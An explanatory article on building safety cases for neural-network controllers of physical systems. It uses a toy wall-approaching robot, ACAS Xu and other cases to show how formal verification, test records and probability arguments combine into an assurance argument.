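# Safety cases for supervised neural-network controllers built on formal verification

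## What is a supervised neural-network controller, and what is a safety case?

A supervised neural-network controller is a neural network trained on labelled examples of correct control decisions to control a physical system, such as an aircraft, a power tool or a cooling plant. The examples often come from an older controller that engineers trust but that is too slow or too large for the on-board hardware. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In many industries, a developer has to write one and a reviewer has to accept it before the system goes into service. Neural networks make this argument harder because nobody wrote the network's rules by hand or can work them out from its thousands of numbers. One way to address this is to prove mathematical statements about the network and use the proofs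 as evidence.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, even when it is an aeroplane. At any moment the plant has a state, for example a position and a speed, and its laws of motion fix how that state changes in response to a control action. The *controller* is the rule that turns the measured state into an action. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a review for the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, write the two as a pair of equations, here in their simplest form:

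x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = κ(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the action, f is the plant's law of motion and κ (kappa) is the controller. One round of measuring, computing and acting is a *control cycle*. Each action changes the state, which is the controller's input in the next cycle. This is *feedback*, and the controller and plant together form the *closed loop*. Feedback can correct a bad decision in the next cycle, or it can lead to states where the next decision is worse.

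A small robot makes a convenient example. It stands p metres from a wall, with p anywhere from 0 to 10. Every 0.5 seconds its controller reads p and sets a velocity v in metres per second, which the robot holds until the next reading. A negative v means driving towards the wall. The plant's law of motion is then a single line:

p(next) = p + 0.5 · v

The safety requirement is that the robot must never pass p = 0.

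### The network as a fixed function

A *feedforward* network consists of layers of neurons, with calculations running in one direction from inputs to outputs. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Layers between the input and output are called *hidden* layers.

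Engineers freeze the weights after training, and from then on the network is an ordinary mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input. For this reason, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues object to calling neural networks black boxes in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. The graph of a ReLU network is also especially simple, consisting of flat pieces that join where some neuron switches between zero and non-zero.

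The robot's controller is about the smallest network of this kind. It has one input (p), two hidden neurons and one output (v):

v = −ReLU(p) + ReLU(p − 2)

More than 2 metres from the wall, both neurons are active, the two p's cancel, and v is a constant −2. Within 2 metres, the second neuron outputs zero and v is −p, so the robot slows as it gets closer, moving at 1 metre per second at 1 metre and half a metre per second at half a metre. Starting from 10 metres, it covers one metre per cycle and reaches the 2-metre mark after eight cycles. The next readings are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 metres.

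### Training by imitation

In *supervised learning*, the training data are pairs of an input and the correct output, called the label. A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. When the labels are an expert's control decisions, the method is called *imitation learning*. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the expert can be a human or another controller. Imitation learning differs from reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error, guided by a reward.

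The robot's expert might be a careful human driver who approaches at 2 metres per second and starts to slow at 2 metres. Pairs of distance and velocity, such as (6, −2) and (1, −1), record how the driver behaves, and a network trained on enough of them ends up with the formula above. Whoever writes the safety case can use the expert as a reference, comparing the network's velocity with the driver's at any distance. But a perfect copy is only as safe as the driver, and between the recorded distances the network's output depends on how training happened to fill the gap.

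The best-known network of this type copies a table of scores from ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for large unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters, rather than training examples, to compute a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. Seven variables define a situation: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

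The full table was too large for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it took hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where neighbouring scores hardly differed left 120 million points with five scores each, a little over 2 gigabytes, which was still too much. New hardware would have needed its own expensive certification, so they wanted something well under 120 megabytes that could run on the old computers.

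They trained the network on the table, with the situation as the input and the five scores as the label. Mean squared error, an ordinary loss function, gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because the best and second-best scores are frequently close. With that loss, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore wrote an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty when the network scores the best advisory too low or another advisory too high. Agreement on the turning advisories rose to 90 to 94%.

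A single network of about 600,000 weights fit in 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. So they split the data by the previous advisory (five values) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine values) and trained 45 small networks, one for each combination. Only one has to run in any given situation, and the array was slightly faster than the table. Each network in that paper has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The 45 networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) later verified in *Reluplex* have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or 300 ReLUs each, and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

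Julian and colleagues ran 10 million simulated encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The first set of 45 networks had 1.85 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table. Two corrections to the training data lowered the networks' rate to 1.45. That is only about 20 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, which may well be chance, and the networks reversed the direction of a turn a little more often than the table did. Overall, the corrected networks seem about as good as the table.

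The copy is not exact, though. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the small-drone variant. Their networks matched the table's advisory in 94.4% of states. In the other 5.6%, the drone would get different advice, and the percentage doesn't show whether any of those states is dangerous.

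In flight, these networks run in a closed loop, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues model as a two-second cycle. In each cycle, the two aircraft move, the software picks the network that matches the previous advisory, that network scores the five options, and the best option sets the turn rate for the next two seconds.

**Networks that copy model predictive control.** The other common expert is an algorithm called *model predictive control* (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to predict the next several steps. It searches for the sequence of actions that minimises a cost function while respecting all limits, applies only the first action, then repeats the search from the new state. MPC handles constraints well, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, which is often too slow on small embedded processors. A network that imitates the solutions is faster, and its running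 time is constant.

Engineers can easily generate labels by running the MPC offline in as many states as they like. The networks also tend to be small. In power electronics, most have one or two hidden layers, according to *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026). Both facts make it easier to prove properties of the trained network.

An impact wrench's hammer strikes about every 27 milliseconds, and its controller has to set a new motor torque every millisecond. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, found that solving the MPC problem took 115.9 milliseconds on average, even on a desktop processor. So they solved it in advance for 1.5 million situations and trained a network on the answers, using a smooth activation function, tanh, instead of ReLU. The network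 took 0.24 milliseconds on average, but its slowest run took 1.64, longer than a cycle. In simulation, it stayed within 2% of the MPC throughout 98% of 35,000 test runs.

On the physical test bench, with the network running on an embedded microcontroller, the angle the controller was meant to hold at each impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the target of 0.2. Benazet and colleagues attribute this to a small mismatch between their simulation and the real tool. So a network can copy its expert closely and still miss the target on the machine if the expert's model of the machine is slightly inaccurate.

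*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) studied a CERN network that imitates a model predictive controller (MPC) for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider, choosing the operating mode and the fan speed. The network had four hidden layers of eight neurons each and was a preliminary version, not the one for production. Such controllers are still uncommon on real hardware; Schoellig and colleagues could point to only a few, in power electronics, robotics and car electronics.

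When the expert is an algorithm, the copying error can also be defined precisely. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) define it as the difference between the MPC's action and the network's action in the same state, and treat it like an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If the MPC can tolerate any disturbance up to size ε, and the network's error never exceeds ε, the network inherits the MPC's guarantees. The hard part is showing that the error never exceeds ε in any state, including states absent from the training data.

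Engineers also call a controller "supervised" when a *runtime monitor*, a simple program that checks the network's decisions or the plant's behaviour during operation, can hand control to a simpler, trusted *fallback controller*. Both senses matter for a safety case because its evidence may concern what the network learned or what the monitor catches. The word "monitored" distinguishes the second sense from the first.

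### The parts of a safety case

The usual definitions come from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). An *assurance case* is a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The argument is "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim", and each claim rests on further claims until the chain ends in evidence. Goal Structuring Notation is a way of drawing this chain as a diagram, so that a reviewer can see what supports each claim.

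For the robot, the parts could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot never passes the wall. |
| Context | One robot on a level floor starts between 0 and 10 metres from a fixed wall and gets a new velocity every 0.5 seconds. |
| Argument | The robot starts in front of the wall, and no single cycle can carry it past, so it stays in front. |
| Evidence | A proof about the network's velocities, a log of test drives, a calibration record for the distance sensor. |
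| Defeater | The wheels slip, and the robot travels further in half a second than its velocity setting implies. |

The context defines the *operating region*, the set of states and conditions for which the engineers claim safety. A robot that starts 12 metres away or on a ramp is outside this region, so the safety case does not cover it.

A *defeater* is a reason that, if it held, would make a step of the argument fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose developers claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence at a higher altitude would defeat that claim. Defeaters can also come from a wrong assumption or incomplete evidence. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers have to refute each defeater raised, change the system so that it no longer applies, or openly accept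 it as a remaining risk.

People who have built a system tend to look for reasons why it is safe. To counter this, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a deliberate search for defeaters and a record of each one, including those the developers refuted. In practice the records are often poor. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and listed 16 things a good record should contain, including who found the defeater, the operating conditions under which it applies, and the remaining risk after the fix.

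### What a formal proof is

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. The model may be the network alone or the network together with the plant's law of motion. It is a separate claim in the safety case, with its own evidence, that the real plant obeys that law.

The robot's network is small enough for a proof by hand. One property to prove is that for every distance p from 0 to 10, the velocity v lies between −2 and 0, so the robot never drives at the wall faster than 2 metres per second and never backs away. The range contains infinitely many distances, but the proof needs only two cases. If p is at most 2, the second neuron gives zero and v = −p, which lies between −2 and 0. If p is more than 2, v is exactly −2. The property therefore holds for every distance in the range, including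 those never tested.

A network with 300 ReLUs has far too many combinations of active and inactive neurons for this, so a program called a *verifier* has to do it. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, takes a property, such as one of the ten they checked on the ACAS Xu networks, and searches for an input that violates it. If no such input can exist, the property holds. If Reluplex finds one, that input is called a *counterexample*. Suppose training had left the robot's network with a weight of −3 on the first neuron instead of −1. Then p = 1 would be a counterexample, because the velocity there would be −3 and half a second later the robot would be half a metre behind the wall.

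A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a false property, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. A safety case requires soundness, because a verifier that approves a false property puts a false statement into the evidence. Completeness is less important, since a verifier that sometimes fails to reach an answer only takes up engineers' time.

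## Why are tests alone not enough, and what does a proof add?

The rarer a controller's accidents have to be, the more test runs it takes to show that they are that rare. Running the controller many times and counting the accidents may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, but an aircraft would need far more runs than anyone has the money or time for.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose that every test has the same unknown chance p of ending in failure, and that one test has no influence on the next. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves

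(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for large n the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A thousand clean runs therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. No number of clean runs can show that it is zero.

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Demonstrating this rate by the 3/n rule takes three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

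In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing a stricter target would need, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They found that testing would take only 16 days for a program that receives one input a month and can be tested at ten inputs a second, but this exception doesn't help flight controllers, which receive ten or more inputs every second.

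Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an assessor's prior belief and updates it with the test results. An assessor with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants even odds that the program will run for a million, must essentially hold that belief before testing begins. The belief has to come from something other than testing, and a proof is one possible source.

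All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, so a test record from one environment does not carry over to another. Butler and Finelli's formula requires a constant chance of failure per input, and Littlewood and Strigini add that the test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation.

The robot from the previous section shows how easily tests can miss a failure. Every drive from the 10-metre mark produces the same readings, so ten thousand such drives amount to one test. A larger network could behave the same way except in a band half a millimetre wide, just above 1.4 metres, where it sets the velocity to −3. From there the robot would travel 1.5 metres in one cycle and hit the wall. Drives from the 10-metre mark go from 2 metres straight to 1 and never land in the band. With random starting distances, about one drive in 2,200 does, so 1,000 random drives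 have a 64% chance of missing it. A sound verifier could not prove this network safe, however narrow the band.

A test record also applies only to the weights that were tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that when engineers fix a fault, the fix may introduce a new one, so confidence has to be rebuilt through further running. Retraining can change every weight in a network, which makes it hard to argue that the old record still applies. Engineers also have to repeat a proof after retraining, but for a small network that can take only hours.

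Simulation makes far longer tests practical. Julian and colleagues could run 10 million encounters for their collision-avoidance networks, far more than anyone could fly. Looking back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has extended the limits of testing. But they say the doubt then moves to the test equipment, including whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that decides what counts as a pass is right.

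### Two highway controllers that passed their tests

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) shows how much tests can miss even when a controller passes them. It takes up a challenge set for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a car follows another in a single highway lane. A neural network reads the positions and speeds and chooses whether to brake, hold the speed or accelerate.

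The researchers used a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to work out from the laws of motion which actions are safe in each situation. Braking always counts as safe when following another car. The other two actions count as safe only if the controlled car could still stop in time after one more control cycle, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and the controlled car's brakes deliver only their guaranteed minimum. A verifier called NCubeV then searched for situations in which braking could still prevent a collision but the network picks an action that doesn't count as safe. If it had found none, the proof would have ruled out a collision with the car ahead for trips of any length.

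These networks learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator called highway-env, not from labelled examples. The lesson still applies to supervised controllers, because neither the verifier nor the 3/n rule uses any information about how the fixed weights were trained. The gaps may be in different places, though. A reinforcement learner rarely encounters an emergency unless the simulator produces one, and recordings of a careful human driver rarely contain one either. Training a network to copy an algorithm should leave fewer gaps, because the algorithm can label any situation, but it doesn't show that there are none.

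The researchers trained a large network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and later a small one with two layers of 16. They changed the small network's training so that the car ahead began an emergency stop with a 15% probability in each control round, and braking could still prevent a collision from 80% of the starting states.

| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs, normal traffic | 0 | – |
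| Crashes in 1,000 test runs, car ahead brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of unsafe decisions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes simulated from those regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes simulated from those regions, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Prebet and colleagues reported in their conference talk that the large network had no crashes in 1,000 runs of the simulator's normal traffic. The 3/n rule would put its crash rate below 0.3%. But when the car ahead braked hard and the network's own car had only its weakest brakes, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Each of these crashes was avoidable from its starting state by braking in time.

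Prebet and colleagues trace this mainly to the simulator. The other cars in highway-env follow a model that traffic researchers developed to study congestion, and they hardly ever brake sharply. The simulator also assumes, contrary to the written specification, that the controlled car's brakes always work at full strength, and it seems to start its runs from a narrow set of situations. So training gave the network little need to learn about emergency stops, and tests in the same simulator were unlikely to reveal that it hadn't.

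A thousand runs with a braking car ahead were enough to expose the large network's problem without a proof. But the small network, which had trained with emergency stops, passed all 1,000 runs with a car braking hard ahead of it, and the verifier still returned 11,059 regions of unsafe decisions. Simulations from representative points in those regions produced thousands of crashes.

The clean test record and the 11,059 regions don't contradict each other. The record puts an upper bound on how often the car crashes from starting states like those the test generator produces. The verifier checks every state from which braking would still help, however rarely traffic leads there, and it gives no frequencies. The number of regions also depends on how the verifier divides the space, so it doesn't measure danger on the road. Some states in these regions may never arise while the network itself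 is driving, but the safety case would have to show this, and the test record alone is not enough.

The two networks also can't be fairly ranked from the table, because the verifier checked the large one with a single car ahead and the small one with up to four. The small network's task was easier in one respect, because the researchers assumed that its car's brakes always deliver the full 5 metres per second squared.

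The study found two further problems, which concern the tests more than the networks. According to the specification, the "brake" action slows the car down. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by one notch, and a simple controller then moves the car's speed towards that target. If the car is doing 10 metres per second and the target is 20, "braking" sets the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The "faster" action can likewise slow it down. The networks that came with the challenge had learned under these rules, so a proof about the specification would have meant nothing for them. Prebet and colleagues changed the configuration and trained their own networks.

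They sided with the written specification, but concede that this won't always be the right choice. Where there is no written specification, the error may be in the formal model.

The researchers found the other problem because the simulator's results contradicted the proof. They replayed the small network's crashes with the car braking as hard as it could from the start. According to the proof, this always prevents the collision, but in the simulator the car still crashed in 181 cases in normal traffic and in 40 cases with a braking car ahead.

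The simulator's arithmetic caused the impossible crashes. The simulator moves the cars in small time steps using the Euler method, which in its simplest form treats speed as constant within each step. A car braking from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs exactly 40 metres to stop, but the simple method gives 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 metres with a hundred. When the researchers used finer steps, the impossible crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. The proof therefore helped check the simulator, and the simulated crashes provided some evidence that the verifier's findings were physically realistic.

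### How a proof and a test record combine

Littlewood and Strigini named two weaknesses of proofs in 1993. A proof may contain an error, made by a person or by the software that produced it. It also applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. They expected better tools to reduce the first problem greatly, but saw no such remedy for the second.

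Tests on the real machine can cover part of this gap, and the arithmetic is short. Call a proof *void* if anything between the proved statement and the real machine has gone wrong, for example a bug in the verifier, a wrong law of motion, or weights on the hardware that differ from the verified ones. If the proof is not void, the failure it rules out cannot happen. All the remaining risk lies in the other case:

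P(failure) = P(void) × P(failure if void)

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives this formula for software in general, with "the software has a fault" in place of "the proof is void".

Take the robot again. Assume that an assessor puts the chance that the proof is void at 1%. Engineers then run 3,000 drives with the real robot on the real floor, from random starting distances, and it never touches the wall. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is at most 0.001 per drive, whether or not the proof holds. The product is

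0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one failure in 100,000 drives. Tests alone would need 300,000 clean drives to support the same figure. At a hundred drives a day, that is more than eight years, against a month for the 3,000.

This calculation multiplies a probability by a 95% confidence limit, which is not quite the same kind of number. Rushby and colleagues use a more careful method, which assumes the least favourable spread of failure rates compatible with the assessor's belief and the clean record. A high failure rate would probably have caused a failure in the 3,000 drives, and a tiny one adds little risk, so the worst case lies in between, at about one in 3,000. With the robot's numbers, the chance of failure on the next drive is at most about 1.2 in a million, so the rough product errs on the side of caution.

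The benefit is greater over a long service life. If q is the failure rate in the case where the proof is void, the chance that the robot gets through n drives without hitting the wall is

0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − q)^n

which never falls below 99%, however large n becomes. Without the proof, an assessor with no prior opinion and 3,000 clean drives could give the robot only about a 1% chance of surviving another 300,000.

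Rushby and colleagues think airliner software certification already works roughly this way, although nobody involved writes the formula down. A new aircraft type may have made only about 1,000 test flights, while its fleet may make 100 million or more over its lifetime. They argue that the approval only has to cover the first months, when few of the aircraft are flying, and that each trouble-free period then supports the next, which has more flights. Their rule of thumb for initial confidence above 90% is that the number of trouble-free flights so far should be at least a tenth of the total number of flights by the end of the next period.

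A proof can be used in the calculation even if it does not cover every input. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a verifier that proves the network's answer is constant in a small neighbourhood around each of many known inputs. If the probability of an input outside all these neighbourhoods is ε, the failure rate is at most ε, provided the proof holds. In the robot's case, ε is added to the product. Leaving one drive in 10,000 uncovered would add 0.0001, ten times as much as everything else together, so small gaps in coverage soon dominate the result.

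### Where do the two numbers come from?

The 1% in the example is made up, which is the main objection to the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat a related case, a safety system with one complex part and one part simple enough that it may be perfect. They acknowledge that an assessor's probability of perfection is a belief about a matter of fact, supported by things like a formal proof, confidence in the specification and a clean test record. Zhao and colleagues also leave open how to quantify doubt about a proof, and expect to need expert judgement.

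The natural remedy would be a track record. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper has a formula for this too. If a method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 99%, the robot's engineers would need 98 earlier proofs of the same kind, all of which had held up in service, and nobody has such a list. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that the field does not collect figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that expensive analyses which find accidents improbable enough "are so often wrong".

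The second factor in the formula also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide that the tests were representative. Littlewood and Rushby warn that an assessor's beliefs about the two factors will generally not be independent, so multiplying separate best guesses is not automatically valid. Suppose the robot's proof is void because the wheels slip on a wet floor, and all 3,000 test drives took place on a dry one. The tests then contain no information about how the robot behaves on a wet floor. If it nearly always hits the wall there, the second factor is close to 1 for wet-floor drives, and the risk on those drives is close to 1%, a thousand times higher than in the example. The large highway network had the same problem, since its clean record came from the simulator whose gentle traffic had shaped its training.

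Littlewood and Strigini defend attaching probabilities to design faults, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and a calculation that yields only a modest figure is still useful. They report that some practitioners they respect disagree, seeing such numbers as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Rushby and colleagues suggest ways to get at least rough values, such as asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems approved on the same evidence they would expect ever to fail.

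For the robot, a rough value for the chance that the proof is void might be enough. If that chance were 10% instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate would rise to one in 10,000 drives, which is still ten times lower than the 3,000 drives can support alone. But this holds only if the drives covered the conditions that could make the proof void, including wet floors.

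## What must the whole argument establish?

The previous section used a single probability to cover everything that could make a proof void, from a bug in the verifier to the wrong weights on the hardware. A reviewer can't do much with one number, so the safety case has to split it into separate claims that engineers can support and others can challenge.

The top claim is that a single robot on a level floor, starting between 0 and 10 metres from a fixed wall, never passes the wall. The only property proved so far is that the network's output velocity lies between −2 and 0 metres per second for every distance in that range. The proof is correct but doesn't establish the top claim, because a network that always outputs −2 has the same property and would move the robot from half a metre in front of the wall to half a metre behind it.

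The argument needs a property that ties the velocity to the distance:

v ≥ −2p

A robot that follows this rule travels at most p metres towards the wall in half a second, which is the distance it has left. The network's output satisfies the rule, because v is −p within 2 metres of the wall and −2 beyond that. Since v is never positive, the robot also never backs away. It is therefore still between 0 and 10 metres from the wall after every cycle, so the same proof covers the next cycle.

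A verifier checks whether the network satisfies a property, but people have to choose that property and connect it to the robot's movement. The safety case has to show that they did both correctly.

### Eight claims and their defeaters

There are several reasonable ways to divide the argument. The table uses eight claims and lists, for each one, the evidence the robot's engineers could offer and the defeater that would most worry a reviewer.

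| Claim | Evidence for the robot | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers found the hazards and turned them into the right formal property. | A hazard analysis and a review of v ≥ −2p against the safety requirement | A hazard is missing from the list, such as a person standing between the robot and the wall. |
| The network has the property over the whole operating region. | A sound verifier's result for every p from 0 to 10 | The verifier ran out of time on part of the range, and the report counts that part as proved. |
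| The property makes the closed loop safe. | A proof that no cycle takes the robot from in front of the wall to behind it | The real loop has a delay that the proof leaves out. |
| The plant model covers the real plant. | Logs of predicted and measured positions, and a calibration record for the distance sensor | The sensor reads too far. |
| The running program behaves like the verified network. | A comparison of the installed weights with the verified ones, and a limit on rounding errors | Conversion to a cheaper number format changed some velocities. |
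| The verification tool is trustworthy. | A second, much simpler program that checks the verifier's proof | A bug in the verifier let it approve a false property. |
| The robot stays in its operating region or leaves it safely. | A runtime monitor that stops the robot when a reading is outside the range | The monitor uses the same faulty sensor as the network. |
| Changes and retraining reopen the case. | A record that ties each proof to the exact weights, cycle time and hardware | Someone makes a change that nobody connects with the proof. |

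The top claim depends on all eight claims, so doubts about them add up. An assessor who gives each a 1% chance of being wrong could have a total doubt of nearly 8%, well above the 1% assumed in the previous section.

Some of these defeaters are easy to work out by hand. Suppose the robot's computer is slow and each velocity takes effect one cycle late. When the robot reaches 1 metre, it still moves at the velocity the network chose for 2 metres. Its positions from there are 1, 0 and −0.5, so it stops half a metre behind the wall, even though the network is the same one that passed verification.

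A small sensor error can also cause a collision. The controller slows the robot until the measured distance to the wall is zero. If the sensor always overestimates that distance by 10 centimetres, the robot reaches the wall when the reading is still 10 centimetres, so it hits the wall before it stops.

A change can break a safety argument without altering the network. If a software update lengthens the control cycle from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds, the robot's positions are 10, 7.6, 5.2, 2.8, 0.4 and −0.08 metres. Rerunning the verifier would produce the same approval as before, because v ≥ −2p is still true of the network, but the step from that property to the robot's movement no longer holds. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns more generally that a change that looks harmless can affect other parts of the argument, and that engineers can trace these effects only if the argument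 shows its dependencies clearly.

### How a proof enters the case as evidence

In Goal Structuring Notation, claims are "goals", the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones is a "strategy", and the evidence at the bottom, such as a formal proof, is a "solution". Engineers can also attach context, assumptions and justifications. *Safety Case Patterns* gives the example of a control system with three hazards. Formal verification supports the claim that the first cannot occur. A fault tree analysis supports the claim that the other two are rare enough, one occurring less than once in a million years and the other less than once in a thousand years. This analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

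In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) translates an argument with the same structure into formal logic so that a computer can check it. The system is safe if the safety claim suits the system and its context, the list of hazards is complete, and the system handles every hazard listed. A theorem prover can check that the conclusion follows from these premises, but not that the list is complete. Rushby therefore has a human reviewer read the hazard analysis and, if satisfied, add an axiom stating that the document is good.

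The theorem prover PVS checks the whole example in seconds and then lists the sign-offs that the conclusion depends on. For the robot, that list would include the hazard analysis, the sensor calibration and the check that the installed weights match the verified ones.

The proof also needs support. In 2009, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York published a generic argument for justifying formal analysis as certification evidence. Arguments of this kind often have two branches. In the robot's case, the claim in the technical branch is that v ≥ −2p holds for every distance from 0 to 10, and the verifier's output supports it. The claim in the confidence branch is that reviewers can believe the output. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the verifier received the right weights and a correctly entered property, and that it has a good record.

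It also helps to build the argument from the proof rather than write it separately. *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code* describes a method that does this for software. The resulting safety case shows the assumptions and outside dependencies that a reader of the proof might overlook.

### Valid reasoning from doubtful premises

In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) distinguishes *logic doubt*, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from *epistemic doubt*, about whether the premises are true of the real system, including its surroundings and hazards. His example is a computer-checked proof that God exists. The proof is formally correct, but most readers will look very closely at its premises.

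Logic doubt is a problem when people check the argument. The designers of Chord, a protocol for finding data in a large computer network, presented it in 2001 as provably correct, but Pamela Zave later showed with a machine-checked model that it was not. Rushby also reports that researchers had found flawed reasoning in several published safety cases, though he didn't know how common this was. Having a machine check the argument can remove most of this doubt, but fewer people can read an argument written in formal logic.

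Epistemic doubt is harder to deal with. The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* challenge the premise that an aeroplane is on the ground exactly when its wheels are turning. When an aeroplane aquaplanes on a wet runway, its wheels may hardly turn. A proof that used the premise would still be logically valid, but its conclusion could be false in that situation. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of argument patterns, similarly states that confidence in a safety argument depends on whether the models of the system and its environment are valid.

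Most of the table's claims involve epistemic doubt. A machine can determine whether the network has the property and whether the property makes the modelled loop safe. It can also check much of the verification tool's work and some of the running program, but it can't determine whether the hazard list is complete or whether the floor is always dry. Rushby suspects that completeness will be much harder to justify, because a reviewer can test a premise that is written down but has to imagine one that is missing.

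Rushby suggests stating what engineers know as simple limits instead of detailed equations. A car's braking model predicts the exact deceleration in any situation, while a safety case may only need the longest possible stopping distance, which is easier to check and to believe. The robot's law of motion says that it travels exactly half a metre for every metre per second of velocity, which no real robot does. An upper limit of 0.6 metres for every metre per second would be much easier to defend. The proof still works, because the network never sets a speed greater than p, and 0.6 · p is less than the distance left. The engineers would then only have to show that the wheels never carry the robot more than 20% farther than the law predicts.

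### Arguments for learned components

Verification of a neural-network controller can be thorough and still check the wrong thing. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May et al., 2007) points out that the code that runs a network is an ordinary program, which could meet the strictest aviation software standard before anyone knew what the network had learned. The weights determine what the aircraft does, and the standard's usual checks hardly cover them.

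Alexander and colleagues thought formal verification unattractive because they doubted that engineers could build formal models that matched both the software and its environment closely enough. They preferred other evidence, including safety monitors. Their main concern was networks that keep learning in flight, whose weights change after any proof. Freezing the weights removes that problem, and verifiers such as Reluplex, which came ten years later, can handle small frozen networks. The doubt about matching the environment remains, and it now applies to the claim about the plant model.

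They also proposed a different top claim, that the new controller is at least as safe as a conventional one. This suits a network that copies an expert. The robot's top claim would then be that it drives as safely as its human driver, with a separate argument that the driver is safe enough. The comparison would have to cover rare situations as well as common ones.

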